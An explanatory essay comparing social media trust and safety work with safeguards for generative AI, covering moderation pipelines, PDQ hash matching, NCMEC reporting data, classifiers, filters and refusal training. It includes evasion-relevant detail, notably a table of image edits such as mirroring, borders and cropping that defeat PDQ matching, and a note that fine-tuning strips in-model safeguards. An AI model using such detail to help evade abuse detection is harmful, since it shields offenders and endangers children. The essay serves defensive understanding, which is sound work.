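# What carries over from social media trust and safety to generative AI

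## What does a trust and safety team do, and what changes when content is generated?

Trust and safety teams write and enforce a service's rules on harmful use. The field grew alongside social media. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok let huge numbers of strangers publish to one another, some of them posted scams, threats and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the companies had to hire people to deal with it. In the Stanford lecture *How do Tech Companies Work*, Stamos (2026) lists twelve kinds of team. Policy staff draft the rules, operations staff run the moderators, engineers build detection software, data scientists measure how much abuse gets through, and lawyers answer official requests. Investigators pursue threat actors, meaning people or groups who abuse a service deliberately and repeatedly.

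Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Their makers soon met many of the same abuses as social media platforms, and used the same tools against them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists automated detection, blocklists, user reports, human review, warnings, bans and appeals, most of which a Facebook moderator in 2015 would have recognised.

Several people have compared the two fields, usually hoping to help AI companies avoid the platforms' mistakes. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) was an early comparison, written for the Mozilla Foundation. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compared the two media feature by feature. Vykhrest (2025) drew on time at TikTok in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*. Carozza and Nossel (2025) wrote *What AI Companies Can Learn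 From Social Media's Tribulations* as members of the Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Most of these writers know the platform side best and have some reason to want its experience to count, but the gap they describe between the fields is real. Callegari, in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, notes that the two communities developed somewhat separately, so a team assembling training data may not know the established procedures for handling illegal files.

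### One uploaded image

Suppose a man posts to Facebook a fake nude picture of a colleague, which he made with an AI tool.

Trust and safety work starts with written rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes about 80 pages of "community standards" on nudity, bullying, fraud, terrorism and much else. Moderators judge a picture by those standards rather than by their own sense of decency.

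Software checks the picture as it goes up. One method, hash matching, compares a short fingerprint of the file with those of known harmful files. The fingerprint is usually a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. If the picture isn't on the list of known files, the system uses a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule, even if it has never seen that item before. The system can remove a clear violation by itself and send a doubtful one to a person. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reports that, for most kinds of violation, software found over 90% of the content the company acted on before any user complained.

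Meta has since chosen to rely more on user reports. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that the filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, that they would need much higher confidence before removing anything, and that Meta would act on milder violations only after someone reported them.

A doubtful picture joins a review queue, which Meta orders by severity, how fast people are sharing the item, and how likely it is to break a rule. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, cases that depend on context go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them on to specialists. Passing a case to specialists is called escalation, a term that also covers referrals to company leaders or outside authorities. Each decision then becomes training data for the classifiers.

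AI now often does the reviewing. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. Meta wanted AI's share to pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Meta reserves certain decisions for people, including final appeals against a disabled account and referrals to the police, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. The company and some of its employees disagree about how well this works. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays employees' complaints about "skeleton teams" and about systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta answers that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes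 than humans and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, because the systems could make fewer mistakes on average while doing worse on the hardest cases.

If the picture breaks the rules, Meta removes it and usually adds a strike to the man's account. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike normally leads to a warning, and strikes two to six suspend particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike blocks him from creating content for a day, and the tenth blocks him for 30 days. He can lose his account if he keeps breaking the rules. Sexual exploitation of adults can lead to extra restrictions from the first strike, and a single post of child sexual exploitation content can be enough for Meta to disable the account. Strikes expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*.

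If the picture had shown a child, Meta would also have had to report it to the CyberTipline, which the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs for reports of suspected child exploitation. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million such reports in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

The man can appeal, and if he wins, Meta restores the picture and cancels the strike. Either way, his case becomes a tiny part of a public statistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives prevalence, the share of all content seen or produced that breaks a rule, estimated from a random sample. Meta bases this on views. In the second quarter of 2026, about seven or eight of every 10,000 content views on Facebook were of material that broke the rules on nudity and sexual activity. Meta also reports precision,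 the share of flagged items that really break the rule. Precision on Facebook was around 91%, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was a mistake.

### One generated image

To make the picture, the man uploaded an ordinary photograph of his colleague to an AI tool and asked for a nude version.

Generative AI companies also have written rules, but at the end of 2025 these were much shorter than those of social media companies. Carozza and Nossel found that OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words long and the policy for Meta's own AI assistant was just over three pages.

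The company can first intervene long before the man arrives, when it chooses what the model learns from. It can search the training data for abuse material and remove it. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov counts this among the minimum precautions for any company with a launched model. Potapov works for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child exploitation.

The next step is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline a harmful request or answer only the safe part of it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company does this for Claude. Anthropic took advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond with care in conversations about self-harm and not simply shut them down. The company also tests models and features before release. When it found that a tool for operating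 a computer could help people produce and spread spam, it built new detection before the launch and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Then the man sends his request. A classifier called an input filter examines the text and the photograph. On its own products, Anthropic also compares uploaded images with hashes of known CSAM. Instead of refusing a suspicious request outright, the system can give the model extra instructions that steer its answer. Anthropic stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases. Gahntz recalls a cruder filter at the image generator Midjourney, which once blocked a list of words about the reproductive system, including "cervix". Anyone who wanted a medical diagram became a false positive, a harmless user whom the system treats as harmful.

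If the request gets through, the model may still decline, or offer to change the background and leave the clothes alone. If it complies, an output filter checks the result. These filters have to be fast and cheap to run because they handle so much text. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, process trillions of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, reports that most teams show users an answer before the check has finished, betting that few answers will be harmful.

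The company also monitors accounts, because one blocked request may be a misunderstanding but forty in an evening probably aren't. Anthropic issues warnings and closes accounts in severe cases. It also uses software to summarize individual exchanges and search the summaries for abuse that shows up only in aggregate. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* described a human review queue here too, in which staff settle edge cases and audit automated decisions. Monitoring is harder when people reach the model through another firm's app. Anthropic advises such firms to store an ID with every call and consider assigning one to each user, since otherwise nobody may be able to trace the abuser.

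Suppose the man gets his picture anyway and posts it to Facebook, where the first pipeline begins. The company whose tool made the image may never learn of the post. It may have attached provenance data, a watermark or signed record showing which tool made a file and how someone edited it, but it no longer controls the file. Potapov describes longer chains, in which an abuser writes a manipulative script with one tool, clones a voice with a second and fakes evidence with a third, so no single company sees the whole scheme. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer, the developer loses sight of how it is used even sooner, and every check after training is up to whoever runs the model.

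### What the two companies can and cannot see

Facebook can sometimes recognise the fake nude because someone has already judged a copy of it. A service that generates the picture has to judge it without an earlier decision to rely on, because the picture is new and no list contains its fingerprint.

There is also usually nobody to report the picture. On Facebook the colleague or her friends might see it and report it, but in the generator only the man who asked for it sees it. A private exchange with a model also lacks the speed of sharing, which helps Meta decide what to review first. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes misinformation classifiers that barely looked at a post's content and relied on the pattern of resharing, because abusers found words easier to disguise than behaviour. AI companies can still compare behaviour across accounts, but they have far less behavioural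 evidence.

The company's role also changes. A platform hosts what the man posts, whereas a generator makes the content and is, in Potapov's phrase, "part of the production process". US law generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts, but Carozza and Nossel report that most legal experts expect no similar shield for a model's answers. The essayist from Meta sees this change in role as partly good news. Platforms spent fifteen years arguing over whether a post should stay up, while an AI company has to ask how its model should respond. That seems right for a question about self-harm or medicine, where a bad refusal can hurt someone. It helps less with the fake nude, because the company still has to decide whether to generate it.

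Users are also less likely to notice that an answer has been shaped than that a post has been deleted. Appel points out that they will usually get some reply from a model, but may not be told what was left out or why. Users who don't know that a filter changed their answer can't appeal the decision.

But the AI company has the advantage of seeing the user's request. A Facebook moderator has only a picture and must guess whether it is real and whether the woman in it agreed to it, while the AI company has the original photograph and an instruction to undress her. Requests often make intent that plain, but not always, because people lie about their purposes, and a message written to coerce a teenager may contain nothing that a filter would flag as explicit.

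The company can also act before anything exists. If the generator refuses to make the picture, the man has nothing to post, at least until he finds another tool, whereas he still has the picture on his phone after Facebook deletes it. This difference is clearer than the one Appel treats as basic, that generative services moderate before the user sees content and platforms mostly do so afterwards. Meta checks posts as they go up and often removes them before anyone sees them.

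An AI company can also change its model for everyone at once. When Anthropic finds a harmful pattern in Claude's answers, it can adjust the model's training or standing instructions, whereas a social media platform can't retrain its users. But a mistake in the model can affect users just as widely. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, the fault was in the product rather than in a user's post.

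Detection software built for one setting may not work well in the other. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested two classifiers designed for AI prompts and responses on posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, did worse than the general-purpose model it was built on across all four sets of posts. Shieldstral, which can be given a new policy at the time of use, caught most of the violations but flagged too many harmless posts. The experiment doesn't show how a social media platform's classifier would perform on chatbot traffic, but it is a reason not to assume that one would work well there.

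### Services that do both

Chat assistants and social platforms both handle uploaded and generated content. Chat assistants accept photographs and documents, which may be copies of known files. OpenAI also hosts content on forums, in a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, and in an Explore feed that it orders partly by recency and likes. There it can remove posts and restrict sharing much as Facebook does, and other people can see the content and complain. Social platforms receive generated material as uploads and carry advertisements for the tools that make it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps, the kind of tool that the man in the example used.

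The methods line up with the stages of the two pipelines as follows.

| Method | Stages for an uploaded item | Stages for a generated item |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Automated detection | Training data, user input, output filter, later spread |
| Classifiers | Automated detection, review queue | Training data, user input, output filter, account monitoring |
| Refusal training | None | The model's own response |
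| Human review and escalation | Review queue, decision, appeal | Testing before release, account monitoring, appeal |
| User reports | After posting | After the response, later spread |
| Warnings and bans | Penalty | Account monitoring |
| Appeals | After a removal or penalty | After a block, warning or ban |
| Investigation of threat actors | Across accounts | Account monitoring, later spread |
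| Provenance data | Automated detection, labelling | Output, later spread |
| Public reports | After enforcement | After testing, after enforcement |

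## Where does hash matching still work?

Once a moderator has removed a fake nude image, Facebook can store its fingerprint, or hash, and recognise the next copy. Hash matching is very good at finding copies of files that somebody has already judged, but it can't do anything else. How useful it is to an AI company depends on how many of the files it handles are copies of such files.

### From picture to fingerprint

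The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash such as MD5, a short string computed from the exact contents of a file. Identical files give identical strings, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) describes how this affected the Australian police. Offenders add text to pictures or convert them to other formats, and apps often re-save them, so the hashes no longer match. An officer then has to look at each copy the software misses, which the paper estimated happened hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australia alone.

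A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the usual choice for CSAM, but users need a licence for it. Facebook published the code of its own method, PDQ, in August 2019, so anyone can see how it works. The documentation of a free version, pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026), lists five steps:

1. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It discards the colours and keeps the brightness.
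3. It smooths the picture and shrinks it again, to 64 by 64.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine. It keeps the strengths of 256 of the broader patterns.
5. It finds the median of those 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 256-bit string that captures the broad layout of light and dark. Compressing a picture mostly damages fine detail, which the program has already thrown away, so few of the bits change. A nearly blank picture has too little structure to produce a useful hash, so the program gives it a low quality score as a warning to ignore the hash.

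To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. If one hash begins 10110100 and the other 10010110, they differ at the third and seventh positions, for a distance of 2 so far. According to pkg.go.dev, Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if the distance over all 256 bits is 31 or less.

### A copy and a new picture

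Hash matching can still match a known file after someone saves it again at 30% JPEG quality. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) did this to 250,000 photographs from Flickr. On average, only about 2 of the hash's 256 bits changed, which is well inside the threshold for a match.

The hash of a newly generated picture should differ from that of the known file in about half its bits, a distance of around 128. When McKeown and Buchanan compared some 50 million pairs of different photographs, the average distance was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. The threshold of 31 is almost 12 standard deviations below that average. Their closest pair differed by only 10 bits, probably because people upload near-identical shots to Flickr and they had removed only exact duplicates.

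They also tried other simple edits, with much less comfortable results for PDQ.

| Change to the picture | Average number of bits changed, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlarging to 150% | 6 |
| Shrinking to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark in the corner | 26 |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 83 |
| Adding a black border | 101 |
| Mirroring | 127 |
| Replacing it with a different picture | 128 |

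A mirrored photograph looks almost the same to a person, but its hash is no closer to the original's than an unrelated photograph's is. Computing eight hashes for each picture, to cover its mirror images and quarter turns, partly solves this problem.

Dalins and colleagues found much the same pattern in 225,887 abuse images from real investigations. They used a threshold of 30, which in practice is the same as 31 because ordinary PDQ hashes have equal numbers of ones and zeros, so they nearly always differ by an even number of bits. After a change of format, 99.96% of the images still matched. But just over half no longer matched after the researchers added a large, opaque police logo in the corner, and cropping less than 5% of an image could be enough to prevent a match. The eight hashes helped with cropped images only if the threshold was raised to nearly 60, which would slow searches and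 produce more false matches.

PDQ works well on files that were changed accidentally as people shared them, but poorly on some that were changed deliberately. The operator can catch more altered copies by loosening the match threshold. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* points out that the operator chooses this setting and that a looser one produces more false positives.

### Why the method suits social media

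The same abuse images circulate for years. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique.

More than half of the images and almost three quarters of the videos in the year's reports were repeats, and software can deal with most of those without a person having to look at them again. These figures are only a rough guide to how much matching could catch. The share would be larger if some files that appeared only once were old ones NCMEC had already catalogued. But companies find known files more easily than new ones, so the reports probably contain a higher proportion of repeats than abuse material as a whole.

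Companies can also share hashes without sharing the pictures. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, gave this as a reason for releasing PDQ, since a small company can benefit from a judgement made at Facebook without ever holding the illegal file. NCMEC analysts check each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. That is few compared with the just over 300 companies that sent reports that year, though some of the others may use different lists.

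### Files that go into a model

Some files that people upload to chat assistants are known abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT for detailed descriptions, or who work the images into sexual roleplay. OpenAI checks uploads against a library from Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, and against files its own child safety team has flagged. It also runs a classifier to detect abuse images that may be new. The method used on social media needs hardly any change here, because the company is again checking a finished file from an identifiable account.

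Matching works less well against "nudify" requests. The man in the example uploads an ordinary photograph of his colleague, which nobody had any reason to put on a hash list. The system would need to recognise what he is asking for, which a hash of the photograph doesn't reveal.

Training data is the other place where existing files enter a model. Developers gather much of it from the open web, which includes abuse images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of LAION-5B. This public list of more than five billion links to captioned images had been used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. The study combined hash matching with classifiers and found over 3,200 entries suspected of linking to abuse images, about 1,000 of which outside checks confirmed.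 LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. But developers had already trained models on the old version, and deleting links from the dataset doesn't remove what those models learned from the images.

Large developers now commonly scan their training data for child sexual abuse material. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all do so, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star. Google and OpenAI found and reported suspected material, while Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that far more companies had asked for help cleaning datasets over the past year.

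### Pictures that come out

Hash matching fails on newly generated pictures. Image generators usually start from random noise, so the same request typed twice tends to give two different pictures. A company could still compare outputs with known hashes in case its model reproduced a picture from the training data, but this would address only a small part of the problem.

NCMEC reports that offenders also use AI to alter existing abuse images of real children, and hash matching may catch some of these. If the edit is slight, the image's hash may still fall within the matching threshold of the original's. If the edit changes the framing or much of the scene, it probably won't, judging by PDQ's performance on crops and large watermarks.

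Hash matching becomes useful again once someone has found and catalogued an image. NCMEC's analysts label the files they review, and its systems then recognise the same files automatically in later reports. This works the same way whether a camera or a model produced the image. Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. NCMEC doesn't publish how many of these are on the list it shares with companies, so it's hard to tell how much matching already helps platforms stop them from spreading.

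Labelling also depends heavily on NCMEC's own staff. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, companies marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated over the same three years, although the reporting form has had an option to do so since October 2023. Google has since begun using classifiers to tag such files.

Even a complete catalogue of hashes would do less against generated images than against photographs, because someone whose generated picture is removed can make another in seconds, and the new one needs its own entry. Hash matching is useful for pictures that people share, such as a fake nude that spreads through a school, but hardly helps with those that one person makes and keeps.

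### What the 1.5 million reports contain

NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. The total covers very different events, and hash matching could have helped with only some of them. The categories and numbers in the table below are NCMEC's, but the last column is an inference from how hash matching works.

| Category | Reports in 2025 | Could matching reach it? |
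|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | Yes, matching produced these reports |
| Other CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | Yes, if the file is known |
| Users altering or otherwise engaging with a CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ | Yes, if the uploaded file is known |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | Sometimes, since the upload may be an innocent photograph |
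| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ | Only copies of catalogued pictures |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | Rarely |
| AI involved in some unclear way | 133,000+ | Impossible to tell |

Excluding Amazon's reports and the unclear ones, about 197,000 reports remain, and about 175,000 of those began with a user giving a file to an AI tool. Matching therefore looks more useful to AI companies than its failure on new pictures would suggest. But the figures probably overstate its usefulness, because companies can only report what they detect, and a known file in an upload is much easier to detect than a new picture made from a text prompt. The figures also leave out apps that anyone can run on a home computer, which send no reports.

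NCMEC has since revised its page. Its total for 2025 is now "more than 400,000", the line for Amazon is gone, and the unclear category has grown from 133,000 to over 200,000. NCMEC doesn't explain the changes, but the drop of 1.1 million fits Amazon's decision to withdraw almost all of its reports.

### Amazon's million false alarms

In 2024, Amazon set up a separate channel for reporting CSAM it found in training data. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC at the time that these reports would lack the detail needed to act on them because the data came from third parties. Amazon sent 30,759 reports through the channel that year. In the first half of 2025, it sent about 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports from all companies.

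The public learned the total number of reports before learning what they were. In July 2025 The New York Times ran the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the Times added a correction the next day, explaining that the figure also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports. NCMEC itself wrote of an "alarming increase", and the press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was multiplying.

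Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had compared training data with hashes of known abuse images, using what the company called an "over-inclusive threshold", and had produced a high percentage of false positives. Amazon had removed the flagged files before training, but its reports gave almost no information about where the files came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that nobody could act on the reports.

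At that point, Amazon still appeared to have found a great deal of real abuse material. In April, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the company to explain its reporting. Amazon (2026) replied that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 detections from 2025 and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and that it had retracted the other 1,093,671. The scan's precision was therefore about 0.4%, compared with the 91% Meta reports for its enforcement against nudity on Facebook.

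A matching system can be right about nearly every file and still produce a figure like this. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,800. But confirmed abuse images made up at most about one in 450,000, so wrong flags far outnumbered correct ones.

The threshold matters more because the lists are so long. Comparing two billion files with a list as long as NCMEC's takes about 24 quadrillion comparisons, and each one could produce an accidental match. If the distances between unrelated pictures followed a bell curve with the spread that McKeown and Buchanan measured, PDQ's normal threshold of 31 should produce practically no accidental matches across all those comparisons. A threshold somewhere in the seventies could produce about a million. The distances between real pictures don't follow a bell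 curve exactly, and Amazon hasn't disclosed which hash or threshold it used, so the calculation only illustrates how steeply accidental matches increase with the threshold.

A loose threshold is reasonable for cleaning training data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions does a developer little harm and missing a real abuse image is much worse. Sending the same million to NCMEC makes it harder for its staff and the police to find children in danger, because they have to sort through the reports. Amazon could have deleted everything its software flagged and reported only what a person had confirmed. It apparently chose to report everything for fear of missing something, and the legal duty to report suspected CSAM gives companies good reason to be cautious.

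### One checkbox

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, put part of the blame on NCMEC's form, which lets a company reporting a file tick a single box labelled "Generative AI". On the day of Bloomberg's story, she complained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the tick could mean a new AI-made image, a text prompt asking for one, a known image that a user had uploaded, or a known image in training data. Unless the company explained which in a free-text field, all of these looked the same. The technical instructions define the box more narrowly, for files the company believes contain AI-generated content. But Pfefferkorn and her colleagues learned from interviews with NCMEC staff in February 2025 that companies used it in several ways. She asked for a form that requires companies to specify what part AI had played.

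NCMEC replied promptly. It was in the early stages of a multi-year project to rebuild its reporting systems, and it agreed that reports should be clearer and more detailed. But it argued that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so even the best form depends on what they enter. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

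NCMEC is right that a better form wouldn't have made Amazon's reports usable. Even with a box for "found in training data", it would still have received a million of them, most about harmless pictures. The form matters more for the headlines, and NCMEC's defence is weaker there, because it knew that the box had several meanings and could have said so when it released the total.

Pfefferkorn also concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were in fact "very low-volume", which now looks too reassuring. NCMEC's later breakdown includes more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, making or trying to make such material. Its staff have labelled about 14 times as many AI-generated files as companies flagged, so the companies' own labels missed most of them. AI-generated abuse was still growing, even though the flood in the headlines wasn't real.

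Amazon staff now confirm what the software finds on the public web before the company reports it, and the reports now include the file and the web address where Amazon found it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. In August 2026, NCMEC told Grassley that reporting by Amazon and seven other companies had improved significantly.

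## How can harmful content be caught when no copy of it exists yet?

Hash lists work best when the same files keep coming back. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a study based on workshops with 43 trust and safety experts, describes the first time NCMEC received a million reports in one day, in 2023. One viral meme was responsible, and NCMEC managed only because software could group the copies. A million different generated pictures would be much harder to group.

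Lists of known content never worked as well for hate speech and scams, because people can word an insult or a false promise in endless ways. Platforms have long relied on classifiers and user reports to catch both. Generated pictures now pose the same problem, and AI companies have adopted classifiers too. They also put filters around their models and train the models to refuse harmful requests.

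### What each check sees

A classifier for new material examines one file at a time. A company can run it on training data, user uploads or images the model has just generated, and Thorn sells its classifier for all three uses.

Input and output filters are classifiers too, placed before and after the model. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. When the man in the earlier example asks for a nude version of his colleague, the input filter checks her photograph and his instruction before the generator runs. Blocking the request at that point takes little compute, but the filter has to predict what the generator would produce. The output filter checks the finished picture and can detect that it is a nude, but unless it also has the request, it can't determine that the woman is real and never agreed to it.

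Refusal training works inside the model, which can draw on the whole conversation and offer a safe alternative. But it gives staff no threshold to adjust during an incident. To change what the model declines, the developer has to retrain it or rewrite its standing instructions, then test whether the change affected anything else.

| Check | What it sees | When it acts | What it tends to miss | What it tends to flag wrongly |
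|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for new material | One file | Whenever the company scans a file | Abuse unlike its training examples | Innocent pictures that resemble abuse |
| Input filter | The request and any uploads | Before the model answers | Harmful requests in innocent words | Innocent requests in alarming words |
| Output filter | The answer or picture | During or after generation | Harm that depends on who asked, or who is pictured | Medical, news or fictional content |
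| Refusal training | The whole conversation | As the model answers | Requests unlike those it trained on | Questions that resemble forbidden ones |

People deliberately evade all of these checks, and some can remove them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) removes safeguards inside a model, while controls that a hosting platform runs outside the model can survive.

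The usual advice is to use several checks together. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, recommends combining detection, refusal and human review, and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah endorse that approach in its foreword. A second check adds more if it fails on different requests from the first. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same things.

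### Recognising a new abuse image

Thorn's classifier is one of the main tools for finding child sexual abuse images that aren't on any list of known material. Hive, a company that offers access to the classifier, describes two steps in its documentation, *CSAM Detection*. Software first converts the image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and deletes the original. The classifier then uses those numbers to give each possible label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. Each company that uses the classifier has to decide what score is high enough to act on.

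*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways developers train such classifiers. Some developers use abuse images that NCMEC or a similar organisation has verified. Others avoid handling illegal material by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. This combination can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit, whereas a classifier trained on real cases can pick up other signs.

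An ordinary filter for adult content is a poor substitute for dedicated tools that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thorn warns that these filters may miss signals specific to CSAM. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* tells developers that its general moderation tool can't replace dedicated detection, and the tool's category for sexual content about minors covers only text.

A developer also cannot rely on having cleaned its training data. A model may learn what children look like from ordinary photographs and what sex looks like from adult ones, and Thorn warns that it may then combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse images. The developer therefore still needs to check requests and outputs.

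In 2025, Thorn's Safer product, which includes the classifier, labelled more than 3.8 million files on customers' platforms as suspected new CSAM. It found nearly 1.5 million files by hash matching. Whether the classifier found more abuse depends on how many of its flags were right, because each flag is an estimate. A hash match normally leads back to a file that somebody has checked.

Until recently, outsiders had no way to find out how well classifiers detected new abuse images. François and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that fewer than five companies sold these classifiers and that Thorn's and Google's dominated the market. They added that buyers typically couldn't learn how often a tool failed or even which training method its maker had used.

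### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 to a chat assistant is harmful, and the company has a filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 are harmless, and it flags about 10,000 of those. Its precision is therefore

99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

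The filter classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly, but about 99 in every 100 flags are mistakes because the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is so low. Amazon's scan of training data had the same problem.

The same filter would look excellent in a test where half the examples were harmful.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision of the same filter |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
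| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

A vendor can truthfully quote the first row to a customer whose traffic resembles the last row, but the customer will get results they didn't expect.

Catching the one harmful request the filter missed would hardly change the precision, so the company has to reduce wrong flags. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless request in 100,000, a hundredth of the earlier rate.

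A cheaper way to raise precision is to send flagged requests to a slower, more careful second check. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That would leave 94 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, for a precision of about 48%, but the system would miss five more harmful requests. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that harmless requests wrongly flagged by the first filter are no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged by the second. Both might well flag a novelist's murder scene, for example.

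The precision a company needs depends on what it does with flagged requests. If the assistant just answers them more cautiously, one harmless request in a thousand gets a needlessly cautious answer, which may be acceptable. If a person spends a minute reviewing each one, the company pays for 168 hours of work to find 99 harmful requests. Sending all 10,000 or so to the authorities would repeat Amazon's mistake with its training data.

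### OpenAI's November 2026 classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for child abuse images, free to organisations it approves. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

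Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, so its precision was 20%. The new tool flags 520 images, including the same 200, so its precision is 38%. Whatever the starting precision, it rises by a factor of about 1.9 (1 ÷ 0.52), because the number of correct flags stays the same while the total falls to 52% of what it was. This is why OpenAI could also say that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse.

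Reviewers gain even more than that suggests, because in this example they look at 320 innocent images instead of 800, a 60% reduction. The higher the old tool's precision, the larger this reduction would be.

The 48% figure doesn't give the precision of either tool, but it implies that at most about 52% of the old tool's flags were right. Otherwise, the new classifier would have had to find more abusive images than it flagged, which is impossible. The figure also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

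Early users reported their own results, which are hard to compare. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This measures precision only for the images the classifier was most certain about. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate depends on the company's banning rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this figure doesn't measure how many innocent cartoons it flags.

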